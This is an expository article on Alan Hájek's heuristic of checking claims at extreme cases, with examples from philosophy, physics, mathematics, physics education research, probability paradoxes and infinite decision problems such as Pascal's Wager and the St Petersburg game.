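# Check the extreme cases: Alan Hájek's heuristic of testing claims at their limiting values

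## What the heuristic says and how Hájek uses it

"Check extreme cases" is advice for testing general claims. It comes from Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University best known for his work on probability and decision theory. It is one of many heuristics he has collected, which are rules of thumb that make hard problems easier without guaranteeing the right answer. He usually illustrates it with the claim that every event has a cause.

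Some philosophers hold it to be a necessary truth that every event has a cause. Ordinary events seem to fit this claim, so it is hard at first to see how to argue against it. Hájek suggests starting with the first event, the Big Bang. No earlier event could have caused it, because there was none. It did not cause itself, and he thinks it equally clear that no later event caused it. So the Big Bang had no cause, and the claim is false. The Big Bang is a counterexample, which is a case that a general claim covers but is not true of.

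A defender can dispute this by suggesting that something preceded the Big Bang, that the past has no first moment, or that a cause outside time produced the universe. But each reply is a large thesis about how the universe began, and defending the claim for windows and stones didn't require one. A philosopher who takes the claim to be a necessary truth must also show that an uncaused beginning is impossible, not just that our universe didn't have one.

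### Running the check

Hájek described the heuristic at length in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches how people can do the most good with their careers. He uses it to look for counterexamples to big philosophical theses. Checking the "corner cases" is easier than searching every case, and if a thesis has counterexamples, they can often be found there. His list of corner cases includes the first, the last, the biggest, the smallest, the best, the worst and the smelliest. He doesn't give a numbered procedure, but his examples suggest a regular order.

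1. State the claim and its scope, meaning the range of cases its author intends it to cover. "Every event has a cause" covers all events, with no exceptions.
2. Find the scales along which those cases vary. Events differ in date, in size and in how much else they contain.
3. Go to the ends of each scale. By date, the ends are the first event and the last. By size, they are something like the decay of a single atom and the history of the universe. Some scales have no end, since there is no largest number, and there one can ask what happens as the value grows without limit, much as physicists do with a formula.
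4. Ask whether the claim holds there. The answer has to come from somewhere other than the claim. Anyone who insists that the Big Bang must have had a cause, because every event has one, has not checked anything.
5. Back off to near-extreme cases, which lie close to the end of the scale and are often more realistic, and see whether the trouble goes away.

The last step is easy to skip, but it changes how we should interpret a failure. The first event in the history of the universe presumably caused the second, if there was one. So "every event has a cause" may fail only for the first event, and a defender could retreat to "every event after the first has a cause" without giving up much. The first event gives no reason to doubt that ordinary events, such as a window breaking, have causes.

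In other cases the argument relies mainly on a near-extreme case. Hájek's example is behaviourism, which he takes to imply that nobody can have a mental life without showing it in behaviour. The extreme case is a mind that produces no behaviour at all, and few people have a settled opinion about that. But Stephen Hawking came close to it late in life. In Hájek's telling, he could move a finger and not much more, yet he obviously had a rich mental life. It is hard to believe that his mental life would have ended if the finger had stopped moving too. Hájek classes this argument under another of his heuristics, which is to show that something is possible by showing that something very similar is. He warns that what holds near the end of a scale need not hold at the end, just as the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on gets as close to zero as you like without reaching it.

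### Why look there

Checking extreme cases helps partly because a thesis about all events covers an enormous number of cases, while the ends of a few scales make a short list. Hájek also says that we spend our lives among normal cases, so the extreme ones do not come to mind unprompted. The same is true of whoever framed the claim. Every event that anyone has watched had other events before it, so a person generalising from those will assume without noticing that every event has a predecessor, which is false of the first event.

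The check is also useful on your own work. Hájek remarks that it is oddly hard to criticise a view you have just written down, though other people readily do so. The heuristic gives you a short list of places to look, which you can use even when you don't doubt the view. An extreme case that is not a counterexample may still suggest something that a typical case would not.

Checking only the extreme cases saves effort but leaves the cases in between unexamined. Edmund Gettier's objection to defining knowledge as justified true belief used ordinary people who have good reasons for a belief that happens to be true by luck. Asking about the first belief or the largest would not obviously have led anyone to these examples.

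### The whole of history

A second example begins with the principle that we should believe only in things that have causal power. Philosophers have used it to argue against numbers, which cause nothing and so perhaps don't exist. Hájek tests the principle at the extreme of how much a thing can contain, using a case he credits to the philosopher David Lewis. The whole of history, taken as one entity, contains plenty of causation, but the whole causes nothing because no further event is left for it to act on. The principle therefore implies that nobody should believe in the whole of history, which seems absurd.

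Backing off from the extreme case helps here too, because history up to last Tuesday did have effects, including everything that happened on Wednesday. Only the whole of history has none. A defender might therefore amend the principle to say that we should believe in things that have causal power or consist entirely of things that have it. The amended principle allows belief in the whole of history but still not in numbers. Lewis's case defeats the principle as worded, but anyone who wants to defend belief in numbers needs a further argument. The defender of the principle must now explain why having causal parts is enough, which the original wording didn't do.

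### From a test to a new position

Hájek thinks the check can be constructive as well as refute claims, and he offers longtermism as a possible example. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter a great deal morally and should weigh heavily in what we do. We naturally think about the near-term consequences of an action. The extreme case is to look ahead to the end of time. Our actions have consequences until then, so perhaps all of those count. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, extended this to all of space as well.

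Here the extreme case raises a question rather than refuting a view. Someone thinking about next year would not have asked whether there is a date after which consequences stop mattering and, if so, why that date. Hájek then retreats to a more plausible position, that maybe we need to look only very far ahead and not to the end of time, but even this is at odds with common sense. He put all this tentatively, as a way one might think of longtermism. It brings longtermism up for consideration but is not an argument that it is true. A critic could accept the question and answer that distant effects are too hard to foresee to guide anyone.

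### How Hájek came to collect heuristics

Hájek trained first in mathematics and statistics and moved to philosophy because he wanted to know what the word "probability" meant. As a graduate student at Princeton, he noticed that good philosophers reused the same kinds of questions. Someone would ask an excellent question after a talk, then ask a different speaker a similar one three weeks later, and it would work again. He began writing down these patterns, and the list now has hundreds of entries. Later, at Caltech, he had ten weeks to show very able students how philosophers work, and he included the heuristics alongside readings from Descartes and Hume.

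Hájek's first chapter on the subject, "Philosophical Heuristics and Philosophical Creativity", appeared in the collection *The Philosophy of Creativity*, edited by Paul and Kaufman (2014). The editors present "check extreme cases" as a way of generating counterexamples. They compare using such heuristics to learning chess, where a player of average talent can become strong by absorbing advice such as "castle early". They also note that another contributor, Berys Gaut, had independently made the same proposal, that heuristics can make philosophers more creative.

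Hájek's chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophical Methodology* followed in 2016. Haug (2017), reviewing the volume of more than 700 pages, judged the chapter really the only contribution that gave practical guidance on how to do philosophy well. An essay in the magazine Aeon introduced the heuristics to general readers in 2017. *Creating heuristics for philosophical creativity* (Hájek 2018), another chapter, addresses the suspicion that rules of thumb are superficial and have no place in a search for deep understanding. Hájek partly agrees, and does not recommend following heuristics mindlessly, just as a chess player should not castle early in every game. He compares the disapproval he has met to the treatment of a magician who gives away the tricks.

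Kelley (2024) has since built on Hájek's project in *Philosophy Moves*. Kelley notes that several of Hájek's heuristics are ways of "checking" for a weakness in an argument, and instead lists moves meant to restart a stalled debate, such as proposing that several rival definitions are all legitimate. In 2025, the philosophy news site Daily Nous published the two lists together in *A Taxonomy of “Philosophy Moves” (updated)*, with "check extreme cases" and "check near-extreme cases" at the top of Hájek's.

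### Rules that fail at the extremes and still serve

Wiblin asked Hájek why we shouldn't concentrate on the middle, since lots of things break down in extreme situations. Hájek first answered that the heuristic is productive precisely because people neglect extreme cases. That explains why the check turns up surprises, but not why a surprise at an extreme should matter. Wiblin suggested, and Hájek agreed, that this depends on what the claim is for. A practical rule for daily life can still be useful if it fails at the Big Bang. But a philosopher who claims that every event has a cause has to account for the first event too, and Hájek said philosophers often make universal claims like this.

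The test therefore depends heavily on getting a claim's scope right before checking its extremes. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, discussing the Aeon essay in WOSU's *How (And When) To Think Like A Philosopher* (2017), uses the remark "everyone likes a good book". Testing it at the extremes of age and character turns up newborns and supervillains. Newborns do not like good books, but no sensible listener would think the speaker meant to include them. Lombrozo speculates that such checks feel unnatural because they conflict with a habit we need for getting along with people, that of reading a loose remark in the way that makes most sense of it. Hájek's own safeguard is the principle of charity, which he applies by interpreting the claim generously and then looking for a deeper objection than the one its wording happens to allow.

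Even a fair counterexample seldom defeats a position. Hájek cites Lewis's remark that philosophical positions are rarely refuted, and names only Gettier and the logician Kurt Gödel as people who may have refuted one. More often, the defender patches the theory after each new problem until it is so long and complicated that it no longer helps anyone understand its subject, even if no counterexamples remain.

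### Whether the moves find truth or only persuade

A commenter named Julian raised a different doubt under the Daily Nous post. Julian agreed that philosophers make these moves, but asked whether the moves are good ones and whether it is important for a theory to cover extreme or near-extreme cases at all.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran replied that people can try a move without first knowing that it is good. They only need to know that it often produces interesting results, and can then see whether it does this time. Similarly, a botanist can learn, without knowing why, that bark texture and leaf shape help to identify trees and that the exact position of the branches mostly does not.

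Julian accepted this but questioned the comparison. Suppose botanists had defined their groups of trees by leaf shape. Looking at leaves would then work perfectly and convince other botanists, but the groups might have nothing to do with evolutionary history. Botanists did once treat some shared features as signs of kinship that they now think evolved separately in distantly related species. Philosophical moves certainly "work" in the sense that they convince other philosophers, but Julian wanted someone to say what else working would mean.

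The challenge still applies to Hájek's list as a whole, because nobody in the exchange had a count of how often the moves lead to truth. The closest thing to evidence came from a graduate student, who had found the heuristics very helpful for following other people's papers but, to the student's surprise, less helpful for writing. Easwaran's reply justifies trying a move, which takes little effort, but it doesn't show how far to trust the result.

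If a claim covers every case, one extreme case that goes against it makes it false, whether or not any philosopher is persuaded. But people can be wrong about whether a case really does go against the claim. Williamson (2023), in the draft chapter *Heuristics*, grants that counterexamples keep theorists honest but warns that there are also fool's counterexamples, which, like fool's gold, can be mistaken at first for the real thing. This mistake is a particular risk with extreme cases. They catch theorists out because nobody has much experience of them, and that includes the person judging the case.

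## Checking a formula at its limits in physics and mathematics

Physicists and mathematicians checked extreme cases long before Hájek recommended it to philosophers, and their checks are easier in one respect because they can often use undisputed facts. When one of its quantities is zero or very large, a complicated formula often has to agree with a simple fact, such as the acceleration of a dropped stone or the volume of a pyramid. Physicists and mathematicians can then compare the formula's result with an answer found another way, whereas philosophers may have to rely on disputed intuitions about exotic cases, such as whether the first event had a cause.

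### Pólya's frustum and Mahajan's easy cases

In *How to solve it*, a mathematician's guide to problem-solving first published in 1945, Polya (2004) applies the check to a frustum, the solid left when a cut parallel to a pyramid's base removes the top. If the height is h, the square base has side a and the square top has side b, the volume is h(a² + ab + b²)/3. When b equals a, the solid is a square column with volume ha², and the formula gives that. When b is zero, the solid is a whole pyramid, and the formula correctly gives ha²/3.

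Both checks are worth making because a wrong formula can pass one and fail the other. A natural guess is to multiply the height by the average of the base and top areas, which gives h(a² + b²)/2. This is correct for the column, but for the pyramid it gives ha²/2, which is 1.5 times the true volume.

The same cases can also help explain a formula that one already accepts. In the Math Doctors' *Frustums*, a reader asks about the square root in the volume formula h(B1 + B2 + √(B1B2))/3, where B1 and B2 are the areas of the two bases, having understood the rest. Without the square root, the formula would give only two thirds of a column's volume. It therefore needs a third term that equals the area of one base when the bases match and is zero when one of them shrinks to a point. The square root meets both conditions, although this doesn't prove that it is the right term.

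Polya also uses extreme cases to refute the claim that the radii of a triangle's inscribed circle and the circle through its three corners never add up to more than its longest altitude. In an equilateral triangle, the sum equals the altitude. Polya then considers a triangle with two equal sides and varies the angle between them. The claim holds as the angle shrinks towards zero. But as the angle opens towards 180 degrees, the altitudes shrink to nothing while the outer circle grows without limit, so the claim is false.

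Polya points out that very flat triangles also break the claim, so the refutation does not depend on whether a completely flat triangle counts as a triangle. A triangle with a base of 20 cm and a height of 1 cm has an outer circle with a radius of 50.5 cm, while its longest altitude is just under 2 cm. Backing off from the extreme case, which is the last step in Hájek's procedure, makes this refutation more secure, whereas it weakened the one in the Big Bang example because the problem disappeared at the second event.

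Sanjoy Mahajan's *Street-Fighting Mathematics* (2010), a textbook of quick ways to get answers without full derivations, has a chapter on "easy cases". Mahajan reasons that a correct formula works in every case, so one may as well start by checking the easy ones. In one example, a student has to find the total area under the bell-shaped curve e^(−αx²) and can't remember whether it is √(πα) or √(π/α). When α is huge, the curve is a narrow spike with almost no area under it, and when α is close to zero, the curve is nearly flat and the area is enormous. Of the two formulas, only √(π/α) fits both cases, but Mahajan points out that √(2/α) would fit them too. At α = 1, √(π/α) is about 1.77 and √(2/α) is about 1.41, so a rough numerical estimate of the area can settle which is right.

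### Special cases and limiting cases

Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, distinguish two versions of the check. In a special case, one puts a value straight into the formula. In a limiting case, one lets a quantity approach a value that it may never reach and asks what the formula tends towards. Their example is an object falling through a fluid whose drag is proportional to the object's speed. Its speed after time t is

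v = gτ + (v₀ − gτ)e^(−t/τ)

where v₀ is the starting speed, g is the acceleration of free fall, and τ is the object's mass m divided by a drag coefficient k. Time zero is a special case, and substituting it gives v₀, as it should. Infinity is not a time that anyone can substitute, so the distant future is a limiting case. The exponential term dies away and the speed approaches mg/k, at which the drag balances the weight. Other researchers use "special-case analysis" for both versions, including some whose studies of students appear below.

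What matters in both versions is that somebody knows the right answer already. Hofmann and colleagues make the point with a block on a slope, for which the standard formula is

a = g(sin α − μ cos α)

Here a is the acceleration down the slope, α is the slope's angle to the horizontal and μ is the coefficient of friction. Nobody knows in advance what the acceleration should be at 27 degrees, so checking the formula there would mean building the slope and measuring. At 90 degrees the slope is a vertical wall. Nothing presses the block against it, so there is no friction and the block falls freely with acceleration g. Since sin 90° is 1 and cos 90° is 0, the formula also gives a = g.

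A useful test case need not be extreme, and some extreme cases may reveal little. For example, if gravity becomes infinitely strong, the formula for the falling object gives an infinite final speed, which is plausible but hardly tests the formula. Choosing a good case therefore takes skill. *Evaluation*, a rubric for grading physics students, rates them as competent only if they find the best case to test, and as still developing if they find one that is merely relevant.

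### A wrong formula that passes

Two masses hang from a light string over a frictionless pulley. If a is the acceleration of the first mass downwards, the correct formula is

a = g(m1 − m2)/(m1 + m2)

Equal masses should balance, and the formula correctly gives zero acceleration. If the second mass is zero, the first should fall freely because nothing holds it back, and the formula correctly gives g.

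But suppose someone squares all the masses by mistake and writes g(m1² − m2²)/(m1² + m2²).

| Masses | Correct formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| m1 = m2 | 0 | 0 |
| m2 = 0 | g | g |
| m1 = 0 | −g | −g |
| m1 = 2, m2 = 1 | g/3 | 3g/5 |

The wrong formula passes every check that the right one does, and its units are also correct. But with masses of 2 kg and 1 kg, it gives an acceleration of about 5.9 metres per second squared instead of 3.3. Formulas with cubes or any other positive power would also pass, so the checks can't rule out infinitely many wrong formulas. To find the right one, we need the physics of the ordinary cases. The difference between the two weights, (m1 − m2)g, has to accelerate both masses, m1 + m2, and dividing that difference by the total mass gives the correct formula.

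Checking how the formula behaves near the special case is a slightly better test. With masses of 101 and 100 grams, the weight of one extra gram moves 201 grams, so the acceleration should be g/201. The wrong formula gives almost twice that. It gives the right value when the masses are equal but approaches it at the wrong rate. But anyone who can work out this near-extreme case has more or less derived the correct formula already.

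The squared masses are an invented mistake, but Eichenlaub and Redish (2018), in *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving*, recorded a real case of a wrong formula passing a check. They interviewed students taking introductory physics for the life sciences at the University of Maryland. One of them, whom they call Alma, was choosing a formula for the area of an ellipse, where a and b are the distances from the centre to the edge along its long and short axes. Alma tested π((a + b)/2)² by setting a equal to b, which turns the ellipse into a circle, and got the area of a circle. The correct formula, πab, passes that test too, and Alma picked the wrong one. Shrinking a to zero would have distinguished the two formulas. The ellipse then collapses to a line with no area, and the correct formula gives zero, but Alma's gives πb²/4.

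Each further check can rule out more candidates, and checks quickly expose many common mistakes, such as an upside-down fraction or a missing term. But passing makes a formula more plausible without proving it. Hofmann and colleagues make a similar point about the period of a pendulum, 2π√(l/g), where l is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. One can reason that the mass shouldn't matter and that a longer pendulum should swing more slowly. The formula meets both expectations, but it would also do so with any other positive number in place of 2π.

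### A failure that uncovers a condition

On a level surface, α is zero and the formula for the block on the slope gives an acceleration of −μg, or −4.9 metres per second squared if μ is 0.5. This implies, absurdly, that a block at rest on a table would start moving by itself.

The algebra is still correct, but the formula is derived for a block sliding down the slope, so that friction acts uphill at its full strength. For a block already sliding along a level table, −μg is right, because friction slows it at that rate. Friction on a block at rest is only as strong as it must be to prevent movement. On a level table, where no other force pushes the block sideways, the friction is zero.

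So the extreme case shows where the formula stops applying. If we ignore the small difference between the friction on resting and on moving objects, a stationary block starts to slide only when tan α is greater than μ. When μ is 0.5, the threshold is about 26.6 degrees, where the formula gives zero acceleration. For this surface, 27 degrees is rather informative after all, because a block released there should barely move.

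Adding "for a block that is sliding down" to the formula is a fair repair. It resembles the defender's retreat to "every event after the first has a cause", but the physicist's change is better justified because the derivation already relied on that condition and the written formula left it out.

### Singular limits

Hájek warned that the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... approaches zero without reaching it. Every term is greater than zero but the limit is not, so a property that holds for every term can fail at the limit. For many formulas in physics, though, letting a quantity go to zero gives the same result as setting it to zero, and physicists speak of doing both. Eichenlaub and Redish collected examples of both phrasings for the Yukawa potential, a formula for a force carried by a particle with mass, which becomes the ordinary electrical formula when the mass is zero.

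At a singular limit, the trend towards the limit doesn't show what happens at the limit itself. The physicist Michael Berry introduces the idea in his essay *Singular Limits* (2002) with a maggot in an apple. Finding a whole maggot after a bite is unpleasant, but finding half of one is worse, and a third is worse still, because the less that is left, the more you have eaten. By this trend, finding no maggot at all should be worst of all, but an apple with no maggot in it is fine.

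If the falling object starts from rest, its acceleration after time t is g·e^(−kt/m). With a mass of 1 kg and a drag coefficient k of only 0.001 kg per second, its acceleration after 10 seconds is still 99 per cent of g, almost as if there were no drag. If it never reached the ground, its acceleration after 10,000 seconds would be less than a hundredth of one per cent of g, and its speed would have nearly levelled off. The speed eventually levels off with any drag, however small, whereas with no drag at all the object would go on accelerating at g for ever.

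The order in which we take the two limits therefore matters. If we remove the drag and then let time go to infinity, the acceleration is g, but if we let time go to infinity and then reduce the drag towards zero, the acceleration is zero. A little drag makes little difference to a short fall but a large difference to an endless one. So when a formula seems to fail at an extreme, the formula and its conditions may still be correct. To decide, we have to work out separately what happens as we approach the extreme and what happens at the extreme itself.

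### Teaching the check

Hofmann and colleagues surveyed 31 members of the physics faculty at the University of Göttingen, from doctoral candidates to professors, about five ways of making sense of equations. These included special cases, limiting cases and dimensional analysis, which means checking that the units on both sides agree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the respondents' average agreement was 0.86 that such strategies are indispensable to physicists and 0.74 that the strategies play a role in their own research. They rated limiting cases harder for students than dimensional analysis, at 0.51 against 0.30. They also saw room to use the strategies more in their own courses. The survey measured opinions at one university, not how often the methods catch a mistake.

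Students seldom use the check on their own. Lenz, Emigh and Gire (2018), in *Surprise! students don’t do special-case analysis when unaware of it*, interviewed eleven introductory physics students, and none of them tried a special case, though six were taking a course whose homework instructions had specifically suggested it. Lenz and Gire report in *Students' lack of awareness surrounding special-case analysis* that one of the interview questions was meant to prompt the strategy. When the interviewers later asked about special or limiting cases by name, nine students didn't remember them and two thought they sounded familiar. The sample is small, but it suggests that mentioning the check in homework instructions is not enough.

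Students who carry out the steps may still not test anything. *Prompting Special-Case Analysis in Classical Mechanics* (2019), a study of homework in a more advanced course, found that few students went on to judge whether their answer was right. *Student Application of Special-Case Analysis for Physics Sense-Making*, which also looked at homework, found that some defended their result by appealing to their "correct mathematics". This is the same mistake as insisting that the Big Bang must have had a cause because every event has one. Both use the claim being tested to decide what the answer should be, but the expected answer has to come from somewhere else.

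Proper teaching seems to help. In *Impact of teaching students to use evaluation strategies*, Warren (2010) tested activities that taught students when, why and how to check units and special cases. Students' understanding of both strategies improved greatly, and the activities had a significant effect on their problem-solving. *Evaluation as a Means for Learning Physics*, an earlier talk by Warren (2005), described a comparison between two large introductory courses to find out whether such activities also changed how students worked on their own. Because the activities taught both strategies together, the gain in problem-solving can't simply be credited to checking special cases. Checking units is easier to learn, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that checking special and limiting cases takes sustained practice.

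In the Maryland interviews, every student who worked on the ellipse thought of the circle unprompted, but nobody thought of flattening the ellipse until the interviewer mentioned a long, skinny one. Most then used that case to find the right formula. The students' physical intuitions about extreme cases were generally accurate, and the interviews suggest that the difficulty lies in connecting those intuitions to the algebra. For example, three students had decided that the stiffness of two springs joined end to end is the sum of the separate stiffnesses. When asked about a very stiff spring joined to a soft one, they correctly said that the pair would behave much like the soft one, although their formula makes the pair stiffer than either spring. They tried to find a better formula, failed, and went back to the sum.

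Another student, Bert, was finding the acceleration of a block of mass M on a frictionless table, tied by a string over a pulley to a hanging block of mass m. The correct answer is mg/(m + M), but Bert made a sign error and wrote mg/(m − M). After the interviewer introduced extreme cases, Bert noticed that the blocks would reverse direction if M were larger than m, and rejected the formula. He then began using the check to build a new one, reasoning that M had to go in the denominator because a very heavy block on the table should hardly move. Eichenlaub, Hemingway and Redish (2016), in *Drawing physical insight from mathematics via extreme case reasoning*, had already described students moving from evaluating answers with the check to generating them.

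Bert eventually considered the correct formula but rejected it because he thought swapping the two masses would leave the answer unchanged, which would be wrong for this arrangement. In fact, the formula gives 3g/4 with 3 kg hanging and 1 kg on the table, and g/4 with the masses swapped.

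## Testing theories of probability and choice at zero, certainty and infinity

A physicist testing a formula for a block on a slope knows that the block should fall freely when the slope is vertical. Philosophers also test theories of probability and choice at extreme values, where a probability is 0 or 1 or a prize is infinite. But they often disagree about what a theory should imply in these cases, so when a formula conflicts with an expectation, the expectation may be wrong.

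### A formula that divides by zero

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, such as rain given a dark sky. Textbooks usually define it by the ratio formula:

P(A|B) = P(A and B)/P(B)

The ratio formula defines the probability of A given B as P(A and B) divided by P(B). For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. When P(B) is zero, the ratio is undefined, because it would require dividing by zero.

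This matters because possible events can also have probability zero. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) takes an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which someone picks a point at random on a perfectly spherical Earth. The point could lie on the equator, but the probability that it does is zero because the equator has no area. Hájek says that if the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is "1/2, surely", but the formula gives 0/0. He concludes that the formula is not an adequate account of conditional probability. He would take conditional probability as basic and define ordinary probability in terms of it.

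A defender can reply that the question has no answer and that our intuitions about infinity are untrustworthy. Hájek thinks this is often the right response. Many people find it absurd that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, and he would tell them to give up that intuition. But he thinks the intuition about the equator has mathematical support. Andrey Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are still standard, knew about the problem and extended the ratio formula to deal with it. The extended formula gives 1/2.

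Hájek also gives a counterexample that doesn't involve infinity. You think a die is equally likely to land odd or even, then learn that it landed odd. The usual rule for learning from evidence makes you certain of what you have learned, so your probability for even drops to zero. The probability that the die landed even, given that it landed even, should still be 1, because anything possible should have probability 1 given itself. The formula gives 0/0 again. A defender of the formula who insists that a rational person never gives probability zero to anything possible would have to reject that rule. This counterexample is stronger than the equator because it doesn't require imagining a line without width.

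### The Borel paradox

Backing off from the extreme case to thin strips around the globe doesn't by itself settle the question about the equator, because the answer depends on the shape of the strips. A strip of even width has some area, so the ratio formula applies to it, and half of the strip is in the west however thin it gets. But Hájek points out that one could also use strips that are wider in the west than in the east. If each strip is twice as wide in the west, the answer approaches 2/3 as the strips shrink to the equator. Anyone who wants to exclude these strips needs a better reason than the claim that they give the wrong answer.

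The Borel paradox, also called the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox, arises with natural shapes as well as lopsided strips. Suppose the random point lies on the circle that passes through Greenwich and both poles, and we want the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator. A third of the circle is that close, and approximating the circle with ever narrower strips of even width gives 1/3. But we can also use ever narrower wedges bounded by lines of longitude, like the segments of an orange. These are widest at the equator and narrow to nothing at the poles, so half of their area is within 30 degrees of the equator, which gives a probability of 1/2.

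Taking a limit can even give a plainly wrong answer. A random point in a strip around the equator has probability zero of being exactly on the equator, because the line has no area. This is true however narrow the strip is, so the limit as the strip shrinks to the equator is also zero. But a point on the equator has probability one of being on it, so this is another singular limit.

Kolmogorov's extension allows both answers, depending on which experiment revealed where the point was. Someone who measured the point's longitude should use the wedges and answer 1/2, while someone who measured its distance from the Greenwich circle should answer 1/3. *Conditioning using conditional expectations* defends this general approach as the right way to handle events of probability zero.

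But the approach gives Hájek less support than he suggests. Meehan and Zhang (2020) report in *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too* that Kolmogorov himself concluded that we can't condition on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero. On this view, "the point lies on the equator" is not enough information to yield a probability of 1/2.

Meehan and Zhang construct a physical version in which two projectiles hit separate obstacles. After impact, each projectile's speed is equally likely to be anything from zero to one metre per second, independently of the other's. The probability that the speeds are above half a metre per second, given that they are equal, depends on how we approach equality. If we start with pairs of speeds whose difference is small and let it shrink to zero, the probability is 1/2. If we start with pairs whose ratio is close to 1 and let it approach 1, the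 probability is 3/4, because slow pairs qualify less often. For example, 0.01 and 0.001 differ by only 0.009, but one is ten times the other.

Taking conditional probability as basic, as Hájek recommends, doesn't remove the difficulty, because many assignments of conditional probability fit the description of the projectiles but give different answers to this question. Meehan and Zhang therefore deny that the description fixes a single answer and look for one in further physical facts. Hájek had said that it mattered only that there was some answer, not that it was 1/2, and the paradox puts even the existence of an answer in doubt. The paradox doesn't affect the die example, because the probability of even given even has only one sensible value.

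### Endless heads

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ, which is greater than zero for every n. An endless run of heads can't be more probable than any of these, so if probabilities are ordinary numbers, its probability must be zero.

An endless run of heads still seems possible, even though its probability is zero. Hájek points out that every other endless sequence of heads and tails has the same probability, so if a probability of zero ruled out endless heads, it would rule out every sequence, and the coin has to produce one of them. By the same reasoning, "at least one toss lands tails" has probability 1 but is not guaranteed, so a probability of 1 is not the same as certainty in that sense.

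Many philosophers dislike giving something possible the same probability as a contradiction, so they defend regularity, the principle that only contradictions have probability zero. To keep this principle, some, including David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. An endless run of heads could then have a positive probability smaller than 1/2ⁿ for every n.

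In 2007, Timothy Williamson argued that even infinitesimals can't give an endless run of heads a probability above zero. Let p be the probability that every toss of a fair coin lands heads. This requires heads on the first toss, which has probability 1/2, and heads on every later toss. The later tosses are themselves an endless series of fair tosses, so the probability that they all land heads should also be p. The tosses are independent, so p = p/2. Infinitesimals obey the same arithmetic here as other numbers, so the only solution is zero.

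Someone who believes in infinitesimal probabilities has to deny that heads on every toss from the second onwards has the same probability as heads on every toss. One reason to deny it is that the later tosses can all land heads even if the first lands tails, so that event can happen in more ways and its probability could be 2p. Williamson had claimed that the two events have the same structure, but Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, accepts that they do not.

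Williamson also imagined another coin, whose first toss happens at the same time as the original coin's second toss. The starting time shouldn't matter, so the new coin's probability of endless heads is p. From then on, the two coins are tossed at the same times and in the same way, so the probability that the original coin's remaining tosses all land heads should also be p.

Howson (2016) disagrees, arguing in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* that if probabilities can be infinitesimal, regularity holds and a basic property of shifts in the mathematical model of coin-tossing fails. A shift moves the sequence along by one toss, which doesn't change the probabilities in the usual model. The later paper restates Williamson's argument in terms of shifts and concludes that the argument still fails.

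Finite cases can't settle this because the two principles never conflict in them. Ten heads in a row are equally likely whether we start counting at the first toss or the second. If we drop the first toss without adding another at the end, the remaining run of nine is twice as likely, but it is also shorter. An endless run is no shorter after we drop a toss, so we have to choose whether to say that its probability stays the same or doubles. Williamson's argument is only as strong as the case for saying it stays the same, though anyone satisfied with real-number probabilities already has the answer zero.

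### Pascal's Wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should cultivate belief in God because it is the best bet. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, sets out the argument in three premises. First, rationality requires us to give God's existence some positive probability. Second, wagering for God, by living in a way that fosters belief, has infinite utility if God exists, while every other outcome has finite utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is for you. Third, we should choose whatever has the highest expected utility, which is found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the expected utility of wagering for God is infinite, while that of wagering against God is finite.

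Most critics have attacked Pascal's premises, but Hájek grants all three and replies that the conclusion doesn't follow. Wagering for God only if a coin lands heads has the same expected utility as simply wagering for God, because half of infinity is still infinity. The same is true of wagering for God only if a die lands six, or only if your lottery ticket wins. Even having a beer has the same expected utility, since there is some small probability that you will end up wagering for God anyway. Everything you might do is equally good by Pascal's standard, so his argument gives no reason to choose belief.

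This problem arises only if salvation has infinite utility. If its utility is a trillion, the probability of God is 1 per cent and we ignore the other outcomes, wagering for God is worth 10 billion and tossing the coin only 5 billion. The coin does worse at any other finite value too. But someone who put the probability of God at one in a quadrillion would value the same wager at only 0.001, which the inconvenience of a devout life could easily outweigh. Pascal needed an infinite reward so that the exact probability of God wouldn't matter, but an infinite reward also makes the exact probability of heads irrelevant.

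The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing the option that gives the best chance of salvation. Hájek finds this plausible but notes that it adds a premise to Pascal's argument. Another repair uses surreal numbers, a system in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole, so the coin toss comes out worse. But adding one to an infinite surreal number also makes it larger. This conflicts with Pascal, who wrote that adding one to infinity changes nothing and regarded salvation as the best thing possible. Hájek thinks no reformulation is likely to succeed.

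The problem with the coin follows from Pascal's own premises by the same multiplication he relied on, so we don't need an intuition about infinity to see it. Deciding what to give up is harder. Practical reasoning is surely not useless, so Hájek concludes that we must reject either decision theory or this simple way of putting infinite utilities into it.

### The St Petersburg game

An infinite expected value can also arise when every prize is finite. In the St Petersburg game, a version of a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. Heads first appears on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value. Because the game can be any length, the total is infinite. A player who maximises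 expected value should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though the chance of winning more than $4 is only one in four.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers this game a liar, because no bank is indefinitely large, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. If the bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the expected value drops from infinity to $41. The first 40 possible lengths still add $1 each. All longer games pay the maximum, and their combined probability is 1/2⁴⁰, so together they add one more dollar.

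| Most the bank can pay | Expected value of the game |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ dollars (about $1,000) | $11 |
| 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million) | $21 |
| 2⁴⁰ dollars (about $1.1 trillion) | $41 |
| No limit | Infinite |

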